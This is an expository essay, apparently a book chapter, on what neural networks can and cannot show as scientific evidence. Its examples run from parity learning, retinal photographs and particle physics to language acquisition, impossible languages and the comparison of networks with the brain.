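Deep learning has no theory that guarantees, in general, that training will find every difference of a certain kind given enough data. With such a guarantee, a failed search would be evidence that no difference of that kind exists. Training fails on some simple problems even though the input completely determines the answer.

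The best-known examples use parity functions. The smallest interesting case is the exclusive or, which the nine-constant network computed. It outputs 1 when the number of 1s in its input is odd. In the general version, there are d inputs, each 0 or 1, and the task is to determine whether the number of 1s in a secretly chosen subset of them is odd or even. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with a hidden layer of 10d units, which is more than enough to compute any parity function. The task became harder as they added inputs, and with around 30 inputs the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

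Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce a network's error, but here a nearly correct rule does no better than guessing. Suppose the secret subset consists of inputs 1 and 2, and the network has learned a rule that uses inputs 1, 2 and 3. Its answer is right when input 3 is 0 and wrong when input 3 is 1, so it is right half the time. A rule that uses any other wrong subset is also right half the time, whether the subset is off by one input or by twenty.

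Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the slopes that gradient descent follows. Let V measure how much the slopes of the loss vary from one secret subset to another. Then, for any given setting of the weights,

V ≤ G²/2^d

where G² limits the average squared size of the slopes of the network's own output. With 30 inputs, 2^d is more than a billion, so the slopes are almost the same whichever subset is the right one. Tiny errors in calculating or estimating them can hide the remaining signal. The theorem applies to any network design, and simply adding layers or units is not a remedy.

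The data nevertheless contain enough information to identify the secret subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when the labels contain no errors, a computer can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations. Each example gives one equation, because its label shows whether an odd or even number of the secret inputs are 1. For 30 inputs, 40 random examples are almost always enough.

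*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't prove that the usual forms of gradient descent can never learn parity. A suitable algorithm can find the subset from the slopes for individual examples, even if their average reveals almost nothing about it. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown. If it is known in advance to include all the inputs, for instance, a suitably designed network can learn the task.

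Small subsets are easier too, but progress on them can be hard to see during training. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who found that gradient descent can gradually strengthen the relevant inputs while the network's visible performance stays flat for a long time. A researcher who stopped training during this plateau would wrongly report that the network had found nothing.

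*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that such failures don't require training to get stuck at a bad solution from which every small change increases the loss. It analyzes a different type of model, a tree-shaped network of tensors, in which a downhill path leads on from a half-learned parity function. The path starts out so flat that it may still be very hard to follow.

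### Parity in number theory and physics

Problems similar to parity functions also occur in real research. The Möbius function μ(n), which is important in the study of prime numbers, is 0 if n is divisible by a square greater than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(35) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, considers networks trained to predict the Möbius function of a number n from either its digits in a fixed prime base or its remainders after division by many primes. He proves that when the numbers are large enough, a network trained by gradient descent with some added noise will almost certainly not do usefully better than one that always answers 0. The result holds for any number of layers of any width. The proof assumes ordinary fully connected layers, standard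 random starting weights, and limits on the number of training steps and their precision.

This fits David Lowry-Duda's experiments with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers learned to predict with some success whether μ(n) was 0, but did hardly better than guessing on whether it was 1 or −1. Mathematicians who used the knot researchers' method might have concluded that the digits are unrelated to the sign, although the digits determine it. Pozdnyakov notes that his proof might not cover other ways of writing the numbers or other training methods, but he doesn't expect them to succeed.

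A physical example comes from the toric code, which protects quantum information by arranging quantum bits on a grid and using checks to detect errors. Each flipped bit changes the results of two neighboring checks, so the number of checks that report a problem is always even. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of networks to reproduce the pattern of check results rather than classify cases. For a grid of 7 by 7 checks, once more than about 10.9% of the bits had flipped, a network failed to learn this rule. The rule holds in every example, but a small group of checks gives almost no evidence of it.

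Kumar and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect changes between phases, which are states of a physical system that differ in kind, as ice and water do. They have proved, for a simplified model of training, that certain phases are hard to learn, so a network's failure can be evidence about the physical system. But the proof covers only the simplified model, so a failure in practice could still have another cause.

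There is no comparable theorem for most scientific data. Researchers can make a failed search more informative by adding a difference of known size to the data. In the retinal example, they could slightly widen the blood vessels in all the women's photographs and train the network again. If the network now succeeds, its earlier failure is evidence against a difference of that kind and size, but not against subtler or more complicated ones.

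### What differs between men's and women's eyes

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) ran the retinal test on a large scale in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 patients from a British study and 999 from American eye clinics. The networks' predictions of sex were measured with the same ranking score as the pneumonia networks. They scored 0.97 on both test sets, which is too high to be explained by luck.

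The amount of training data mattered a great deal. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) lists ranking scores of 0.72 for a study that trained on 1,746 images, 0.78 for its own study with 3,306, and 0.93 for one with 173,819. A group with a few hundred images might have found nothing.

The test shows that the photographs differ, but not how. The cause could even lie outside the eye, for instance if one clinic with an unusual camera treated mostly men. Other results make it less likely that such a cause explains the whole difference. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a network developed by Edward Korot and colleagues classified 86.5% of photographs correctly on data like its training data, and 78.6% on photographs from another source. The network was less accurate on the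 new source but kept most of its advantage over guessing.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the difference with saliency maps (heat maps). For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks that predicted less accurately, so they may not show what the best networks relied on. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that one later study pointed to the fovea, where vision is sharpest, and another to the optic disc.

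Delavari and colleagues treated such maps only as a source of ideas. They trained a network to predict sex from images of healthy eyes, then used heat maps and images altered so that the network rated them more male or more female. These suggested that men have more prominent blood vessels, a more prominent optic disc and a darker area around it. The researchers defined 14 measurements of these features and compared men and women on 100 new images. Nine differed significantly, and the researchers tested those again on 400 more images.

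The table gives each difference between the sexes as a fraction of the typical spread within a group:

| Measurement | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of vessel junctions and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
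| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness around optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

All nine differences shrank. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the largest differences in a small sample, because luck helped make them large. Without the second set of images, the area of the optic disc would have looked like a discovery, especially since the heat maps had highlighted the disc. The five confirmed differences are also a little less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests treated each image as a separate case and the 400 images came from only 297 patients.

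The confirmed differences are small. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages differ by 0.30 standard deviations, the best guess of a person's sex from that measurement is right only about 56% of the time, though a network could combine many such measurements. Delavari and colleagues also say that their network uses these differences, since the ideas came from the network, but that doesn't follow. To test this, they would have to change only the vessels in an image and see whether the network's answer changed.

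Nearly a decade after the first result, the explanation is still incomplete. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, call the features behind the networks' predictions elusive. In earlier work, they used 42 measurements of color, shape and vessel position to identify sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. Women tended to have more oval optic discs and vessels closer to the fovea. Yamashita and colleagues compare this accuracy with 97% for AI, but the 97% is a ranking score. Korot and colleagues' network had a ranking score of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. The measurements may therefore come closer to the networks' accuracy than the comparison suggests, although the studies examined different populations.

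The networks may also rely partly on features that no human has a concept for. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) contrasts such networks with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

Researchers can also easily draw a conclusion that their test didn't address. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to predict sex from retinal images of people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels. They chose men and women of similar age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and the better network had a ranking score of 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the center of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The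 team hypothesizes that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes. But healthy eyes also differ by sex, so a network could reach this score even if the disease developed the same way in both. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare the changes the disease causes in men and in women.

### Correcting a network's measurements

Delavari and colleagues used another network to trace the vessels before measuring them. Scientists increasingly use networks this way, as cheap measuring instruments, and base general claims partly on their outputs. If a network's measurements are biased, a larger dataset will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

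Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a way to correct for this without knowing how the network works. Suppose ecologists want to know what share of a region's forest plots people have cleared. They take satellite images of 20,000 randomly chosen plots, and a network labels 42% of them as cleared. The ecologists also visit 200 other randomly chosen plots and run the network on those. It labels 84 of them as cleared. In 14 cases (7%) it counts a plot as cleared when the forest is still there, and in 6 cases (3%) it misses a clearing. It therefore overcounts by 4 percentage points on balance, and the corrected estimate is

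42% − (7% − 3%) = 38%

The uncertainty has two sources. One is the correction, which rests on only 200 plots. The network's error is +1 in 7% of cases, −1 in 3% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The other is the network's count on the 20,000 plots, where the variance is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436. Together they give

standard error = √(0.0984/200 + 0.2436/20,000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The ecologists could also ignore the network and use only their visits, which found 76 cleared plots out of 200. That gives 38% as well, but with a standard error of 3.4 points.

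| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's labels, uncorrected | 42% | 0.3 points | 41.3% to 42.7% |
| 200 visits only | 38% | 3.4 points | 31.3% to 44.7% |
| Network's labels, corrected | 38% | 2.2 points | 33.6% to 42.4% |

The uncorrected network gives the narrowest interval, but if the true share is 38%, that interval does not contain it. With the correction, 200 visits give as much information as about 470 would without the network.

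As with the two-sample test, a bad network reduces precision and not validity. If the network labeled 42% of plots as cleared purely at random, its mistakes would still cancel out on average after the correction. But the standard error would be about 4.9 points, worse than using the visits alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this loss by choosing how much weight to give the network. The estimate becomes

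share cleared among visited plots + λ × (network's share on the 20,000 − network's share on the 200)

With λ = 0 the network has no influence, and with λ = 1 we get the original correction. The method sets λ from the data. For the random network, λ would be close to 0. In the main example the best value is about 0.77, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.1 points.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the network must not have trained on the cases used to correct it. A large network can memorize its training examples, as the experiments with random labels showed, so if it had trained on the 200 plots, it might make no mistakes on them. The ecologists would then make no correction and report 42% with great confidence. Using data on house prices, Song and colleagues show that training and correcting a network on the same cases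 makes the intervals too narrow, so they miss the true value too often.

In the basic version, the checked cases must also be a random sample of the same population. If the ecologists visited only plots near roads, they might find mistakes that are rare elsewhere and miss those that are common in remote forest. Some extensions can adjust for this if the chance of a visit depends only on recorded facts, such as the distance to a road. But if landowners who have cleared their forest refuse visits, the 200 plots give a biased picture of the region. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried failed in such situations, including the one that uses no network.

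All this helps with the general claim about the region, but not with claims about individual plots. The network still mislabels about one plot in ten, and the correction doesn't show which ones. An official who wanted to fine a landowner based on one label would need to send someone to check the plot.

### Weighing the evidence for a new particle

Particle physicists use networks as evidence in an unusually demanding way. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, up to a billion collisions occur each second. Physicists want to know whether a few of the recorded collisions produced a new particle (the signal), or whether known processes (the background) account for all of them.

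For a collision with measurements x, the most useful quantity is the likelihood ratio:

r(x) = probability of x if the collision is signal / probability of x if it is background

One way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses is to take the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observed data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test detects a real signal more often than one based on this ratio. Physicists can simulate particle collisions under either hypothesis, but they usually can't calculate the two probabilities, because the same measurements could have arisen in an enormous number of ways.

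A network trained on simulated collisions can estimate the ratio, since its output s corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s). The networks that Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained in 2014 to separate signal from background can do this. In a Higgs boson measurement released in December 2024, the ATLAS collaboration at the collider used networks to estimate likelihood ratios for collisions that produced four electrons or muons.

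No theorem guarantees that a trained network's estimate of the ratio is accurate, so physicists calibrate it by checking it against further simulated collisions and correcting it if necessary. For instance, an output of 0.8 should correspond to a ratio of 4. If only 70% of the simulated collisions with that output are signal, the right ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3, and the physicists can use that instead.

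Small errors matter because physicists multiply the ratios from many collisions. If each ratio is 1% too high, the product for 1,000 collisions is too high by a factor of about 21,000. Physicists can also calibrate the combined score. They simulate the entire experiment many times without the new particle, run the same networks on each simulation, and see how often the score is at least as high as the one from the real data. This shows how surprising the real score would be if only known processes were at work, even if the networks' ratios are wrong.

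A simpler analysis just counts collisions. Suppose the simulation predicts that known processes will produce 100 collisions with an output above 0.9, and the detector records 140. The count should vary by about √100 = 10, so the excess is 4 standard deviations. With a worse network, 400 background collisions might score above 0.9, along with the same 40 extra ones. The count would then vary by about 20, and the excess would be only 2 standard deviations. A worse network might make the physicists miss the particle, but it wouldn't make them more likely to announce one that doesn't exist.

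But all of these checks use the simulator, which could be wrong. If known processes produce 130 such collisions instead of 100, an excess of 40 becomes an excess of 10, which is less than one standard deviation. The discovery would then be false even if the network were perfectly calibrated on simulated data. Physicists allow for this by including the simulator's uncertainty. If the prediction of 100 could easily be off by 20, the combined uncertainty is √(10² + 20²), or about 22, and the excess of 40 is less than two standard deviations.

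The simulator does have known weak points. Boge and de Regt explain that quarks from a collision combine into larger particles before reaching the detector, through processes that physicists only partly understand. A network that uses many measurements at once may respond to details of these processes that the simulation gets wrong and nobody has thought to check. Opacity makes this harder to notice, since the physicists don't know which details affect the output. They can compare the network's outputs for simulated and real collisions in an energy range where they expect no new particle, and correct the simulation if the outputs differ. They then have to assume that the correction also holds in the range where they are searching.

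## Testing general hypotheses about learning, language and the brain

Particle physicists use networks as instruments, but linguists and psychologists sometimes study the networks themselves as examples of learners. They can choose every word a network reads, retrain it from scratch and test it on thousands of sentences, which nobody could do with a child. They hope to use such experiments to test general hypotheses about what it takes to learn a language or how brains recognize objects.

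### One success or many

Compare two hypotheses about English:

- Some learner without built-in grammar can acquire the rule for forming questions from as much speech as a child hears.
- Learners without built-in grammar always acquire that rule from as much speech as a child hears.

The hypothesis that some learner can learn a rule is existential, so a single network that learns the rule would prove it. Failures can't refute it, because a different network might succeed. If the hypothesis is instead that learners of some kind always do something, one clear failure refutes it, while successes only add support. Scientists more often claim that learners of some kind usually do something, and to support that claim they need results from many networks or a theory that covers them.

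Opacity is a minor problem when testing an existential hypothesis. A network that forms questions correctly on a well-designed test has shown that it can, even if nobody knows how. Researchers do need to know what the network was trained on, since training on similar questions would make its success less impressive. They also need a test that cruder methods fail. If a program can pass just by counting which words tend to follow which, passing doesn't show that a network has learned the rule for forming questions.

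Suppose five networks that differ only in their random seeds all learn the rule. If training fails for a share p of seeds, the chance that all five succeed is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%. So at 95% confidence, five successes rule out only failure rates above about 45%. Ten successes lower that limit to 26%, and a hundred lower it to 3%.

Researchers can draw random seeds by computer, but they can't draw a random sample of all possible network designs or all possible childhoods. To extend a result to untested learners, they need a reason to think that the differences from the tested ones don't matter. A mathematical theory of deep learning would supply one, but without it they usually can't say in advance whether a result depends on the number of layers, the training text or the seed. It is even harder to test the hypothesis that brains do something the same way,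 because that also requires evidence that brains resemble the networks in whatever features produce the result.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

To turn "The girl can sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. When a sentence has more than one "can", the one in the main clause moves, so "The girl who can swim can sing" becomes "Can the girl who can swim sing?" A child who heard only simple sentences might conclude instead that the first "can" always moves. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences children hear would show them which rule is right. Yet children apply the right rule before they are five. Chomsky and others infer that children have inborn biases specific to language, an inference known as the argument from the poverty of the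 stimulus.

The argument assumes that no learner without such biases could do the same with the same input, so one successful network would refute it. Ordinary language models don't qualify, because they are trained on trillions of words. Children have heard roughly 50 million by the age of five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Since 2023, a competition called the BabyLM challenge has therefore limited training data to 100 million words in its main category and 10 million in a smaller one.

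The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The boys sing" and "The boys sings". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. PoSH-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built, has 4,500 pairs about constructions that feature in the poverty argument. Bazin and colleagues collected these results:

| Learner | Words of training text | Test | Score |
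|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 65% |
| Individual adults | | BLiMP | close to 90% |

GPT-BERT looks close to human, but its training was not very childlike. It learned partly by filling gaps in sentences using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 only predicts the next word. About 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a much larger language model wrote. GPT-BERT may therefore have benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

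The 2025 challenge, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), also limited repetition to the equivalent of ten readings of the full word allowance, which still lets a network in the 100-million-word category process a billion words. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but no entry in the 100-million-word category had a higher overall score than the previous year's winning method.

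*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese. By May 6, the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word category was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In the 10-million-word category, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71% for a network with only 12 million weights. The organizers' GPT-BERT, retrained mostly on next-word prediction, scored 72%. The earlier GPT-BERT had scored 81% with the same number of words but different text and a different training method, so the same design can score differently depending on how it is trained.

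PoSH-Bench tests the disputed question more directly. One construction it tests is the contraction "wanna". English speakers can say "Who do you wanna kiss?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine. Nobody explains this to children, but by about age four they judge such sentences much as adults do. Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of models on 10 to 100 million words and varied how many direct examples of the constructions the text contained. The neural networks did better than chance overall after 10 million words, but improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 did barely better than chance on questions like the one about the girl who can swim, even with more text.

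Yang and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the idea that such generalizations require inborn syntax. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute the poverty of the stimulus argument nor prove that inborn grammar is necessary. Their more cautious conclusion fits the existential hypothesis better. A score of 65% shows that networks learned something relevant from little text, but no network has yet mastered a disputed rule, which a refutation would require.

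Wilcox and other organizers of the challenge (2025) are more positive. They say models can learn robust generalizations about language from about as many words as a person encounters, though not yet by mechanisms that people could plausibly use.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that networks and children learn differently. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. If networks learned as children do, the more childlike input should have made a difference. This argument is weaker because it generalizes from a few small models and linguists disagree about how much speech to children matters. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, hear very little of it. Other studies in the review gave different results, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments GPT-2 did better with the childlike text.

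In *Language Models as Models of Language*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière is hopeful about such experiments, though he calls the available evidence tentative. He treats language models as idealized learners that can narrow down theories of language acquisition if researchers control the training text and also intervene inside the networks to see what causes their behavior. He thinks it is too early to dismiss the models on the grounds, often given by critics, that they capture how people use language but not the knowledge underlying that use.

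### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky has also argued that language models can teach us nothing about human language because they learn impossible languages, which no child could acquire, just as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering the English text from the BabyLM challenge to make new languages. For some, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. For others, they applied the same shuffle to all sentences of the same length, or reversed part of each sentence.

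The researchers trained GPT-2 on each language with five different seeds and measured its perplexity on new sentences in that language. A perplexity of 50 means the network is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. GPT-2 learned English faster than the impossible languages. It did worst on the random shuffles and next worst on the fixed ones.

The result for random shuffling is weak evidence about GPT-2, because any learner would struggle. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random adds at most log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 bits per word. Even a perfect learner's perplexity could therefore be about 2^2.2 ≈ 4.6 times as high as for English. A fixed shuffle adds no such uncertainty, since anyone who knew the rule could undo it. GPT-2's trouble with fixed shuffles therefore shows that it learns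 some orders more easily than others.

The most interesting impossible languages are those with rules that require counting. In one, Kallini and colleagues removed the ending from verbs like "reads" and put a marker, S, four words later:

- Control language: "She read S the long letter twice."
- Counting language: "She read the long letter twice S."

GPT-2 learned the control language better. But Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the other language both requires counting and separates the marker from the verb. Human languages have many links between distant words, but these links depend on phrases, not on counting. A fairer comparison would use a language with the marker at the end of the object, as in "She read the long letter S twice." If GPT-2 learned this language as easily as the control, counting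 would be the likely reason the other language was harder to learn, and if it didn't, distance might be the reason.

Later studies gave mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) trained GPT-2 on several languages and on altered versions of each. The model usually learned a real language better than its altered versions, but no boundary separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models often learned the impossible version more easily. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found an advantage for natural language, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81 for a reversed version. That experiment used one training run per language, so it can't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

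Taken literally, Chomsky's claim covers all language models and all impossible languages, so it is false if even one model learns one impossible language less easily in a fair comparison. The fixed shuffles seem to provide such a case. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) uses the same logic against the opposite claim, that language models share people's biases. If a model easily learns even one language that people can't, it is not an adequate model of human learning.

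Both refutations can be right, because language models may share some human biases and lack others. To find out which biases they share, researchers would have to test many model designs and languages, or explain how a design produces a bias. They also need better evidence about people. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary, because it doesn't measure how far each one departs from the rules of human languages.

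### Ten networks that differ only in their seeds

The evidence so far has been about behavior, but neuroscientists also compare the inside of networks with the brain. Many of these studies have used a single trained network. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, tested whether another network of the same design would give the same result. They trained ten such networks on the CIFAR10 photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, scoring from 84.4% to 85.9%.

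The researchers then showed all ten networks the same 1,000 new photographs. For each layer, they measured how differently a network responded to every pair of photographs, which gives 499,500 distances. They compared networks by these distances rather than unit by unit, because hidden unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to hidden unit 12 in another. If two networks treat the same photographs as similar, their lists of distances should match.

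The lists matched well in the first layer and less well in later ones. In the last layer, the distances in one network accounted for only 44% of the variation in another's. Training networks on entirely separate photographs of the same kinds of objects produced about as large a difference. The figure fell to 71% for a second design, and to 62% in one layer of AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists often use.

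The networks were much more alike in how they represented categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's responses to all the cats, all the trucks and so on, the distances between these averages in the last layer shared 88% of their variation across networks. Most of the differences were in how the networks arranged individual photographs within a category. Training rewards a network for separating cats from trucks but hardly constrains where it places one cat relative to another.

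As the section on predictions explained, underspecification means that networks with equal test scores can behave differently on unusual images. Here, such networks also differ in their internal responses to ordinary images. Mehrer and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from groups of networks, much as psychologists test groups of people. The researchers could measure every response, so opacity is not the main difficulty. But they had no theory to predict which features would vary from seed to seed, so they had to train the networks to find out.

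### Do networks grow more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. If they do, a finding about one network would be more likely to hold for others, and perhaps for brains.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. Other recent work is more doubtful, partly because different measures of similarity give different results.

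To compare two networks, researchers can take each of 1,000 inputs, find the ten others that each network treats as most similar to it, and count how many appear in both sets. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, with 1 as a perfect match.

Large models can get high similarity scores partly by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to measure what scores would occur by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA then largely stopped increasing with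 model size, but neighbor overlap still increased, meaning that larger models became more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the way the correction handles the best match across layers could have removed a real trend in CKA, and they think the question of overall convergence is still open.

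Similarity can also come from a network's design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that training had made them less alike. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that training made image-recognition networks more alike, so this too may depend on the kind of network.

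*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess the convergence hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. They could count two representations as the same if each value in one network is a weighted sum of the other network's values. With 1,000 inputs and layers of 1,000 or more units, researchers can usually find weights that do this exactly, even if one network is random, so convergence is almost guaranteed. Convergence almost never happens if the definition instead requires every pair of inputs to be the same distance apart in both networks.

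For now, findings about which things a network treats as similar are safer to extend to other networks than findings that depend on exact distances.

### Predicting the brain without explaining it

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, describes a typical problem in research on hearing. Neuroscientists might ask whether part of the brain processes the pitch and timing of sounds separately or together. They can build a model of each possibility and see which better predicts brain activity. A network trained to classify sounds may predict the activity better than either model, but nobody designed it to process pitch and timing in a particular way, so its success doesn't show which possibility is right. Critics say that neuroscientists have replaced one black box with another.

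The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a broader objection in a 2022 critique of neural networks as models of human vision. They argue that high prediction scores don't test hypotheses about why the predictions succeed. In ordinary photographs, for example, an animal's shape and skin texture are correlated. Suppose a brain region responds only to shape, a network responds only to texture, and their responses have a correlation of 0.8 across the photographs. The network will account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the region's activity even though it responds to a different feature.

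Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by making images with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly answered "elephant". Bowers and colleagues want neuroscientists to rely more on experiments like this, which change one factor at a time, and less on competitions over which model predicts best. Their criticism would apply even to a fully transparent network, although transparency would make such a mismatch between networks and people easier to find.

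Others worry that complex models can't give understanding at all. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares a simple formula for estimating arm movements from brain activity with a recurrent neural network that predicts them better. She sees a trade-off between accuracy and understanding, because the network's equations would be hard to grasp even if someone wrote them all down.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with using it to understand the brain. Researchers may learn little about the brain from a model that is easy to understand, and more from a difficult one once they have interpreted it. They also point out that scientists combine information from many sources and don't expect one model to provide the whole explanation.

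Their distinction is right, but it doesn't show that interpretation will succeed in a particular case. They also make their claim only for models that people can feasibly interpret. For general hypotheses, researchers can sometimes learn what they need without reading the weights. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on images with scrambled textures, it relied much more on shape. This showed that the network's earlier reliance on texture came largely from the training images and was not inevitable for that design.

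### When failures stop counting

A supporter of neural networks as brain models can blame the cat-and-elephant result on the photographs. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2023) defend this kind of answer in describing what they call the neuroconnectionist research programme. They take the idea of a research programme from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme has a core that researchers don't give up after one failed prediction, and more specific assumptions that they do revise.

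The core claim here is that neural networks are a good language for stating theories of how the brain computes. The specific assumptions concern a network's design, its training data, the task it learns and the rule that changes its weights. An experiment can refute a model built on one combination of these assumptions without refuting the core claim, and researchers then try another combination. Doerig and colleagues therefore judge the whole approach by whether it keeps producing new insights, which they believe it does. They think it is a mistake to judge it by the failures of current models.

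Protecting the core of a theory is normal in science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they tried to explain it in the same way by proposing another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

A rescue is worth taking seriously if it predicts something new that could turn out false. The claim that the training photographs caused the preference for texture passes this test, because it predicted that training on different images would change the preference. The retrained network also coped better with several kinds of image distortion. If researchers instead adjusted a network after each failure just to pass that one experiment, and learned nothing about the next, they would protect the core, but it would no longer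 explain much.

The core can also become untestable if supporters weaken it. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so the claim that some network computes what the brain computes is close to trivial. No experiment could refute this existential hypothesis. To say something about the brain, researchers have to specify the network designs, tasks and kinds of training they mean.

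Without a mathematical theory of deep learning, it is hard to check researchers' explanations for a failed experiment. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers could use Newton's theory to work out how large an unknown planet had to be and where to find it. Researchers have no theory of deep learning from which to work out how much a change in the training data should alter a network's behavior, or what else should change with it. They can therefore nearly always suggest that another design or more realistic data would have worked. Until a theory can rule out some of these excuses, researchers can state before an experiment which assumption they will blame if it fails, and what else they should observe if that assumption is at fault.

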